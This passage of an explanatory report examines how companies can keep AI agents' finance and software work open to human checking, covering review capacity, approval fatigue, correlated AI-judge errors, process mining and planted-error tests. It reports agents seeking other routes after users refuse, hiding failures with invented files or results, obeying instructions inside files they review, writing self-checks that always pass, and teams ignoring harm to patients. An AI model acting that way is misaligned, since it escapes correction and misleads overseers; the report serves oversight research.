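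Lapses of judgement are harder for a reviewer to catch, because the instructions may not mention the point. An experienced finance manager would expect a company to draw on an agreed credit line when it needs to. A reviewer who has never managed a company's cash has no such expectation to check the spreadsheet against.

The agents' own checks rarely fill this gap. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, the summary cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks it summarized had broken. Grok 4.6, for example, wrote a summary that counted cells containing the word "FAIL". A check that had crashed showed a different error, so the summary did not count it.

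As agents improve, the errors that an untrained reviewer can find are therefore likely to disappear first. The company may well be better off with fewer mistakes, but a growing share of those that remain are ones that only someone able to do the work could find.

AI reviewers could take over some of this checking. In *FrontierFinance*, a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently scored the agents' work higher than human experts did, even with detailed grading instructions. The later test had better results with narrower questions, such as whether a formula contains a typed-in number. Its AI reviewer agreed with experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions, although it missed about 11% of the faults they had found. Poeltl and colleagues checked the final answers against a correct solution, which a company normally doesn't have, instead of relying on the AI reviewer's judgement.

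These scores will soon be out of date. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best models available for *FrontierFinance* in April, but by October the leading agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The kinds of error may last longer than the scores, since misreading and poor judgement were the strongest agents' main problems in October.

### A company that doubled its output

All of these tests examine an agent's work in isolation, but in a company, colleagues, reviewers and customers might catch its errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a real company as it moved to less human checking. The staff were programmers rather than accountants, but the study is some of the best evidence that such a change does not have to lead to disaster.

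In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. In a study of 196,212 changes proposed by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. AI may not explain all of the increase, and the study's main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

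The new code does not appear to have been much worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and there was no sign of extra repairs in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The typical change had become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Human checking declined. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviewers commented on about 39% of all changes at first, but only 21% by the end. The decline is unsurprising, since each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

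The rate of reversals may have stayed stable because the human reviews that disappeared weren't catching much, because the AI reviewers caught the same faults, or because faults got through that nobody had noticed yet. Hao He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. Still, a serious fault in software that customers use every day has a fair chance of being found within weeks. Errors surface more slowly in a finance department, so the same figures there would be much weaker evidence that few errors were getting through.

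Human review of code has also become thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was about eight percentage points lower. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for AI-written changes and to 46% for the others. Some of the others may have involved AI that left no trace.

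At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, the benefit also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only about 12%, which could be due to chance. Naur would have expected old programs to be harder to change, because fewer people still understand them. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. Payroll and accounting systems are often among a company's oldest software, so the company may gain less from using agents to change them.

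The study covers 28 months, which is long for research on AI agents, but AI wrote most of the code for only about five of them. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025. At the Finnish accounting firm, seven years passed before anyone found out what the staff had forgotten. To learn whether agents have the same effect, researchers would have to test a finance department's staff with planted errors over several years of month-end closes.

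## Which failure patterns are likely to recur with AI agents

Nobody has run a test like that yet, so the best guide is whether the conditions that produced earlier failures also hold when a company uses agents. We can predict very little just from the fact that Horizon and AI agents are both software that can be wrong.

| Earlier failure | What produced it | Do agents bring the same condition? | Will it recur? |
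|---|---|---|---|
| Steps nobody knows about | Software did them well for years | Yes, and agents may add steps that no instruction mentions | Likely |
| Checkers who share an error | The same training, instructions or data | Yes, even with models from different companies | Very likely |
| Too many warnings | Frequent, uninformative, mostly harmless requests | Yes, unless software answers most of them | Already common |
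| Old rules that stay active | Nobody had the job of removing them | Yes, in permissions and instruction files | Likely |
| Records used as proof against people | One side held the records and courts trusted them | Depends on contracts and law | Uncertain |
| Knowledge held by one employee or supplier | Others had no need to learn | Less for employees, more for suppliers | Likely for suppliers |

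### Steps nobody knows about

The Finnish accountants missed an adjustment because their old program had made it for them and the people planning its replacement didn't know that. An agent that works well creates the same gap in knowledge, since managers have little reason to ask what steps it takes until they replace it.

With agents, auditors may also have no written rule to find. A programmer had to write the rule for depreciation differences before the old program could apply it. An agent told to close the month's books might record the difference only because its model learned about such entries in training, and the next model might not record it.

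*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most rarely watched their agents work. When they reviewed the results, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

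The interviews took place in mid-2025, and newer agents probably forget less. But better memory wouldn't stop people from reading an agent's plan instead of checking its work. Agents' logs may make a lost step easier to recover if the company keeps them.

### Checkers that share an error

At Citibank, three people approved a wrong payment because they all believed the same wrong rule. AI reviewers can also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This implies that when one model was wrong, a second model was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been unrelated.

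The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, and results from picking the better answer may not carry over to accounting. Still, the three models come from different companies, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent checks.

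The evidence on reviewers that use the same model as the worker is more mixed. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a small Gemini model solved 52 of 100 difficult mathematics problems. It solved 58 after a review by the same model, a gain that could be due to chance, and 64 after a review by a model from another family. The same-model reviewer rejected 85% of the wrong answers, but it also rejected 35% of the right ones, compared with 2% for the other reviewer.

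In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model's ability may have mattered more than using two different models. Song also couldn't verify some of the records.

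Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. Merely telling a model that the action was its own did not have this effect. A company can avoid part of the problem by starting the review of an agent's work in a new conversation.

Even a reviewing model very different from the one that did the work can't catch an error in the instructions if it has nothing else to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers need both different models and an outside standard. Citibank's staff had a mistaken belief about the PRINCIPAL field. If the bank had given that belief to three unrelated models as the rule, all three would probably have approved the payment.

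### More requests than anyone can read

Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Agents that ask permission before each action can teach people the same habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. That rate would be fine if nearly all the requests were harmless, but in an Anthropic test described by the website Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

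Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used these data to justify making automated approval the default, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The classifier doesn't get tired, which breaks with the old pattern. But it was judging whether commands were dangerous, which doesn't cover errors such as an incorrect accrual.

People can approve forbidden actions even when they have few requests to review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made only 12 decisions each. In one scenario, an agent may send an external auditor only summary totals from supplier invoices. It asks to send report.csv to the auditor, an approved recipient, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. Across all scenarios, volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions when they saw an ordinary approval message, 32.5% when the screen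 showed the original restriction and a complete log, and 24.2% when it also linked the relevant steps.

The improvement from linking the steps could be due to chance, and the volunteers took twice as long as they did with the ordinary message. Half of the requests were forbidden, so they had much more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one forbidden request a month.

Users often respond by turning approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review. But Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

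### Old instructions and permissions

Knight Capital left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped using the code. Agents can similarly accumulate permissions they no longer need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that users who choose "always allow" to avoid repeated requests quietly widen what the agent may do later. A permission to read supplier files for one reconciliation could still be active when the agent is doing something unrelated. Agents can also go beyond their task while staying within their permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way to reach the same goal after a user refuses a request, which doesn't help if the user objected to the goal itself.

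Standing instructions cause a similar problem. Many agents read a file of them at the start of every job. Suppose someone adds "ignore differences under 50 euros until the new bank connection works" and forgets to delete it. The agent may go on ignoring these differences for years.

Asking another agent to review the file may not help much. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that three leading agents found only 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns people had raised about such files. In several cases, the reviewing agent obeyed the instructions it was supposed to check.

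The main difference from the Knight case is that an accountant can read an instruction file without knowing how to program. This makes the problem easier to fix, but someone still has to be responsible for reading the file and removing instructions that no longer apply.

### Records used against people

Horizon's errors ruined people because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records and the courts presumed that the computer was working. Agents don't make either condition inevitable, and they could even leave better records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before the agent takes it and keeping tamper-evident records, which reveal any later alteration, typically added only 8.3 milliseconds. They could also partly reconstruct who was responsible when the usual logs were missing.

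A tamper-evident record shows that nobody changed an entry, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. At Dalmellington, such a record would have preserved all four entries for the single £8,000 delivery.

Approval requests also create a new way to blame people. If a clerk clicks through 200 requests a day and one goes wrong, the clerk's name will be beside it, and a manager may treat that as proof that the clerk checked it. Lee Castleton's signature on his branch accounts was used against him in much the same way. The presumption that a computer was working properly also fits agents badly, because an agent can get the same case right one day and wrong the next without any fault that an engineer could find.

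### Knowledge held by one employee or supplier

The Finnish firm depended on one key user and on the program's vendor. In a company that uses agents, the key user may be whoever writes the instructions. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study considered the instruction file their most important asset. Another needed a separate team to set up the agent and thought that team had probably chosen the model.

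If the key person leaves, the file stays and an agent can answer a newcomer's questions about it, so the loss is less serious than it was for the Finnish firm. But dependence on the supplier may get worse. The Finnish firm's vendor could explain its program's calculations, and staff could still open an old copy offline. A model's developer can't list the rules the model follows in the same way, and the company can't keep using a model the supplier withdraws unless it runs a downloaded copy.

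### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, they argue that people who follow and approve an agent's many steps gradually lose the attention and skill they need to intervene. They add a new risk. If developers use people's approvals to train agents, tired supervisors will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful supervision even harder.

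The cited studies support parts of this argument better than the whole. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews show that developers take shortcuts and find unfamiliar code hard to review. But each developer gave only one interview, so the study can't show that anyone's ability declined. Other evidence comes from blog posts, an anonymous Reddit post, and people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

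The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a Polish colonoscopy study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study's nineteen experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so differences between the patients or seasons could explain some of the drop.

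A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study and can't rule out a small loss, but it makes a large, general one less likely.

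There is good evidence that people supervise agents badly, and Anthropic's test suggests that they get worse within a single session, though rest might fix that. The evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is much weaker. The Finnish case and the experiments with programmers show that people can forget a task, or never learn it, when software does it for them. But this is probably because they stop practising, and someone who supervises an agent while still doing some of the work may lose very little skill.

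Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Their reply to the idea that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary is stronger, because users can want conflicting things and a perfectly obedient agent would still carry out a mistaken instruction.

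The training loop is plausible, but it has been proposed only as a possibility. To test it, a developer could check whether agents trained on tired people's approvals write more persuasive summaries without doing better work.

### Agents that leave problems to each other

Companies may also split a job among several agents, which creates a problem familiar from human organisations. Each agent does its part and assumes that someone else is responsible for the whole. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up by comparing single agents with teams of the same model.

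In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 or less. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between staying within the cost limit and treating enough of the patients with sepsis.

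Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

An AI model then read the agents' records and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, made excuses for it or left it to others. This resembles the behaviour of people who know about a problem but lack the authority or will to act.

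More review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points.

These results call for some caution because the model that read the records knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement, and all the agents were Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. But the same condition could easily arise in a finance department. If one agent posts depreciation, another prepares the tax return and a third checks the ledger, none of them may be responsible for the difference between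 the book and tax depreciation schedules.

### Managerial work

An auditor can check an agent's account reconciliations against bank statements, but has no equivalent record for checking how an agent allocates tasks, approves exceptions or judges performance.

Suppose an agent gives Anna 16 difficult invoices that take half an hour each and gives Ben 48 easy ones that take ten minutes each. Both work for eight hours, and the agent reports that Ben is three times as productive. The figures are correct, but a reviewer who doesn't know how the agent divided the work will wrongly conclude that Anna is less productive. If the agent uses this result to decide who gets the next assignment, it will be relying on a difference that its own division of the work created.

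Exceptions are hard to audit for another reason. A manager considers one because the normal rule doesn't seem to fit, so an auditor can't check the decision by recalculating it. SAP's catalogue includes an agent that decides requests that have waited too long. It would leave a record of its decisions, but the auditor would still need some idea of what a reasonable manager would have done.

The evidence here is limited. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, and in some teams a senior partner delegated through four managers. Teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, most clearly with Claude Opus 4.1, an older model. However, another AI model did the scoring, and the researchers did not test agents that manage people.

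Human managers are also inconsistent and biased, and often keep no useful record. A company can give an agent the same request 20 times with only the employee's name changed, which wouldn't work with a human manager, who would remember the earlier requests. This test would expose some kinds of unfairness, though the company would still have to decide what a fair answer is.

### How agents could make work easier to audit

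Agents may well reverse much of the damage that older software did to human auditing. Until now, a clerk who wanted to know why a program had produced a number usually needed a programmer. An agent can explain the code in ordinary language, trace the number back to the invoices, list every rule that affected it and answer follow-up questions. Documenting a program with 20 years of patches was rarely worth the cost, but an agent can do it much faster.

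This weakens the case for Naur's and Weizenbaum's pessimism about old systems. If staff at Knight had asked an agent what the reused flag did, it might have found Power Peg before the new code went live. Staff could also have checked the explanation by running the old code on a test order to see whether it stopped. An agent might still not discover why the original programmers wrote a rule, but learning that the rule exists solves a large part of the problem.

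Like conventional software, AI agents can check every item instead of a sample, but they can also interpret contracts and other text that conventional tests can't. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer compared drafts with companies' financial statements. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. But almost every review checked either everything or nothing, depending largely on the costs given in the reviewer's instructions. A company that tells its reviewer to save money may therefore get no checking.

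One agent can usefully audit another, despite the errors they share. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that independent AI reviewers improved agents' programming work, while self-checking helped little for the resources it used. The reviewers helped more when they looked at the agent's changes than when they read the history of how it had made them.

That last result fits the main weakness in the case for agents, that an agent's explanation of its own decision may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its reasons roughly 10% of the time, and just as confident then as when it was right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers, and in which agents hid failures by inventing files or results.

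An agent is more useful for auditing conventional software, or records it didn't produce, than for auditing its own decisions. When an agent explains what a depreciation program does, someone can check the explanation by running the program. But if it explains why it rejected an employee's expense claim, the explanation is only more output from the same model. A reviewer can compare the explanation with the receipts and the policy, which shows whether the decision was justified but not how the agent reached it.

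### Changes that nobody made

An agent that passed a test last month may behave differently today, even if nobody at the company has changed anything.

Agents vary from run to run, so a company learns less from a single test of an agent than from a single test of conventional software. If an agent makes the same mistake at random in 5% of runs, a tester who runs the case once has a 95% chance of missing it, and needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reperformance, in which an auditor repeats a procedure to check its result, also becomes less informative, because if the two answers differ, the auditor doesn't know which one is typical.

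The model can also change while the company's instructions stay the same. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, replacing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview widened the gap between the team and a single agent from 36 to 59 points. In the news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company that tested the new model only on that task would have thought it made teams safer.

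GAO's rule that agencies must test every change works only if somebody knows a change has happened. Companies can often request a particular version of a model but may find it hard to confirm which one they got. Song, for example, recorded which models he had requested but not which versions produced the responses.

A supplier can even replace human approval with an automated check by changing a default setting. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code for several types of customer, including teams. A company that relied on its staff to approve each action could lose that control without anyone there deciding to remove it, although customers could choose a different setting and the automated check may well be better.

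## Ways to keep automated work open to human checking

A company can't stop a supplier from changing how an agent works, but it can arrange its own records, staff and limits so that somebody is likely to notice a change. Most of these measures are old, but few of them have been properly tested in an office.

### Logs that lead back to a document and an instruction

When an agent pays an invoice, the log should identify the invoice file, the amount, the versions of the instructions and the model, and the person or rule that authorised the payment. An auditor who finds one wrong payment can then list every other payment the agent made under the same version of the instructions, which helps limit the damage.

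The accounting software should write the log entries, since agents sometimes cite the wrong document or describe work they didn't do. The software can record which file an agent opened but not whether the agent used the contents, so somebody still has to compare a few invoices with the entries. Logging takes little computing power. A bigger drawback is that the log also shows how fast each clerk approves things, which a manager could use to pressure staff.

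### Process mining

Process mining software works out which steps a process really followed from the time-stamped entries that business software already keeps. Each entry needs at least a case number, a step and a time. Here is a log from an invented company where every invoice should be received, then approved, then paid:

| Time | Invoice | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 101 | Received | Agent |
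| 09:02 | 102 | Received | Agent |
| 09:03 | 102 | Paid | Agent |
| 09:20 | 101 | Approved | Anna |
| 09:21 | 101 | Paid | Agent |

No single line looks wrong. The software groups the lines by invoice and puts them in order, which gives received → approved → paid for invoice 101 and received → paid for invoice 102. It then counts how often one step directly follows another and maps the results. The map has three arrows, including one straight from "received" to "paid". The software also compares each invoice's path with the intended one and reports that invoice 102 skipped approval.

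A person still has to find out why. Perhaps invoice 102 was for 40 euros, and somebody had let the agent pay small amounts by itself without updating the official description of the process.

The best evidence for process mining comes from *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs as an Analytical Procedure in Auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014), which applied it to a bank's purchasing data. The study found payments that nobody had approved and cases where one person had done two jobs that should have been separate. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data with conventional methods and missed these problems. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one organisation.

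Process mining records which steps were taken, but not how well anyone did them. Anna's approval looks the same whether she read the invoice or just clicked. The method also misses any step that appears in neither the log nor the official process, as happened with the depreciation differences at the Finnish firm. Most of the effort goes into combining logs from different systems and looking into harmless deviations. Agents will probably produce more harmless deviations because they vary the order of their steps, so it makes sense to check only the few rules that matter, such as approval before payment.

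### Workflow records and diagrams

Two papers from September 2026 propose records that are easier to read than a log. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping one "workflow record" for each process. It would describe how the process worked before the agent, what the agent may do, where people review or override it, and what happens when it fails. It would also list significant errors, the total time people spend on checking and repairs, and the effects on their skills.

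For supplier payments, such a record might show that the agent saves 30 hours a week but staff spend 22 hours checking and correcting its work. A new manager could also use it to learn which approvals are supposed to exist. The proposal came from a workshop, and nobody has tested it. Somebody would have to keep the record up to date, and process documentation usually fails because this isn't done.

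In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a program that turns an agent's log into a diagram after the agent finishes. Each box is a step, the arrows show where the data went, and users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs of office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews. In 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, they correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

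The diagram helped most when the error changed the path of the data. In one task, the prompt had mixed up two groups of articles, so each group went to the wrong place. Five of six people noticed the error with the diagram, and one of six noticed it without. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. Three of six people noticed with the diagram and two of six without. The diagram made little difference there because it showed the data following the correct path, and the reviewer had to question the place name.

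Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who had accepted a bad result likened this to reading a bank statement and assuming the summary is correct without checking each entry. But participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with.

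The study's more serious weakness is that every run contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work. The diagram may also be less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, because an AI model draws it and Zekun Wu and colleagues had refined the program on the same tasks they used in the study.

### PISTA, an agent that pauses

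A reviewer who sees the work only at the end has to reconstruct many decisions at once. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, April 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent meant to avoid this. PISTA pauses when it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the step and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original version. The pauses mainly help the user learn how the result comes about while it is still easy to change.

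Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals each did one task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. The tasks included calculating prices with a lookup formula and removing duplicates.

| Average result | PISTA | Ordinary agent | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% | None reported |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | None reported |
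| Relevant points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 | p = 0.015 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | p < 0.001 |

Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the ordinary agent. They averaged 4.00 prompts with the ordinary agent, while the paper gives the PISTA average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

So people could explain the work better, but there is no good evidence that they did better work. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors they would have missed in a later review. That conclusion rests largely on what participants said, because the difference in problems detected was only about one for every three sessions, and the count includes some problems that the tool flagged. A trial this small could easily miss a rise or fall of 15 percentage points in the success rate. Participants may also have given richer explanations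 partly because they had just read PISTA's.

Only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that displayed the underlying formulas, much like the Finnish accountants and their F1 key. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore felt less need to check thoroughly, which could be sensible or the start of complacency. Sessions lasted an hour, so the trial can't show whether people would still read the explanations at the fiftieth pause of the day. The approval data from Claude Code suggest that many wouldn't, so a company should probably use pauses only for steps that are hard to reverse.

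### Keeping the knowledge in the company

None of these records help a reviewer who doesn't know what the result should be. Companies have several ways to keep that knowledge alive:

| Measure | What staff do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic manual run | Do a small part of the month's work by hand and compare it with the software's result | A few hours a month |
| Rotation | Swap processes with a colleague for several weeks | Slower work while they learn |
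| Test without the system | Solve sample cases, including unusual ones, with the software switched off | Writing the cases and marking the answers |
| Process owner and deputy | One named person must be able to explain the process, and a deputy takes over regularly | The time of two skilled people |

There is little evidence for any of the four. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control for operators of industrial plants. The Finnish accountants recovered their skills through workshops and compulsory courses, but nobody measured the recovery. Jiaying Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers stay competent only if they regularly do substantial review work and see the AI fail, which is plausible but also untested.

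A study of pilots gives some idea of what staff should practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

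If accountants are similar, a manual run should consist of a few cases that need judgement and little arithmetic. Each quarter, an accountant could take one machine and work out both depreciation schedules, the entry for the difference, and what would change if the company sold the machine. That might take an hour. Repeating 500 ordinary entries would take much longer and probably teach less.

Job rotation and deputies protect against a different risk, that the only person who understands a process leaves. A deputy who never does the work offers little protection, so the deputy should close the books whenever the process owner is on holiday. Rotation also brings in people who may ask why a step exists. But if people rotate too often, nobody stays long enough to learn the unusual cases.

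### Checks that don't rely on the agent

A small conventional program can check an AI agent's depreciation figures by recalculating them from the purchase price, the date and the tax depreciation rate. The check is useful only if somebody writes the program from the tax rules, without copying the agent's method. The main drawback is that somebody has to update the program when the law changes. That work may still be worthwhile, since it gives at least one employee a reason to read the new law.

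Reconciliation with an outside record exposed Citibank's error, but an agent can make such a record less independent. If an agent downloads the bank statement, converts it to a spreadsheet and then reconciles the ledger with that spreadsheet, a mistake in the conversion could affect the check. The reviewer should sometimes get the statement directly from the bank. The PCAOB amended its evidence standard in 2024 partly for this reason, and auditors must now consider whether a company could have altered electronic information it received from outside sources.

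Spending limits work like the hard limits on trading orders. A company could let an agent pay up to 500 euros per invoice and 5,000 euros a day in total. The daily limit caps each day's losses, even if the agent makes hundreds of small wrong payments. However, legitimate payments sometimes have to wait for a person to approve them.

In a staged rollout, the agent first works alongside the existing process without paying anything, then handles a small share of the invoices, and gets more as the results come in. If staff check 300 randomly chosen invoices properly and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%:

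(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This applies only to errors that staff can recognise and to the kind of invoices they tested. A test on three hundred ordinary invoices in March reveals little about how the agent will handle the year-end close, so the old process should stay available at least until the agent has completed one. Birmingham's council would have benefited from a stage like this, although running two systems at once is expensive.

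### Planting errors to see whether reviewers notice

A company can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Somebody outside the review team alters a few transactions, keeps a list of them, and makes sure that none leads to a real payment. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose the company plants 20 errors in a month, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewers catch about 60% of both:

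real errors ≈ 30 ÷ (12/20) = 50

About 20 real errors have therefore got through. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors, and the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Planting errors every month and combining the results would narrow the range.

This measures whether reviewers know enough and pay enough attention, which very few other checks do. It may also improve their attention. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Most invoices are correct, so reviewers have the harder task of finding rare errors.

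Planted errors take work to prepare, and staff may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, particularly if managers use the results for pay or discipline. Managers should tell staff that the programme exists, and when results are poor, they should first ask whether staff had enough time to check. Whoever plants the errors also has to know the work well. If everyone in the company has forgotten about depreciation differences, nobody will think of leaving one out as a test.

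### How many transactions can a team review?

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 transactions a day, and four reviewers each have five hours a day to check them, or 1,200 minutes in total. A proper review means opening the source document, comparing it with the order and the contract, and deciding whether the entry makes sense. If that takes 10 minutes, the team can properly review 120 transactions, or 12%. If managers insist that the team review everything, reviewers have 72 seconds for each transaction.

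This example assumes that 20 of the 1,000 transactions are wrong, that a proper review catches 80% of the errors it covers, and that skimming catches 5%, the rate at which people stopped dangerous commands late in a session in Anthropic's test. The company can also flag 100 transactions as risky because they involve a new supplier, changed bank details or an unusually large amount. The table shows the average number of errors the team catches per day, depending on where the errors are.

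| What the team does | 12 errors in the risky group, 8 elsewhere | All 20 errors in ordinary transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reviews 120 at random | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reviews all 100 risky ones and 20 others | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Reviews 70 risky ones and 50 others | 7.1 | 0.9 |

Sampling by risk catches about five times as many errors as random sampling if the company has guessed the risks correctly, but does worse than random sampling if it hasn't. For example, if an agent misread the discount terms on routine invoices, most of the errors would be in transactions that nobody had flagged as risky.

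Even a small random sample will usually expose a repeated error before long. If the team checks 20 ordinary transactions a day, it has about a 30% chance of noticing at least one of the 20 errors on the first day and an 83% chance within five days. Checking 50 a day raises the first-day chance to 59%. Once the team recognises one wrong discount, it can search for the others.

The 5% catch rate for skimming is a guess when applied to invoices. If reviewers still caught more than about 10% of errors at 72 seconds per invoice, skimming every invoice would catch more errors than carefully checking a random sample. A company can test this by planting errors and comparing how many reviewers catch with each method.

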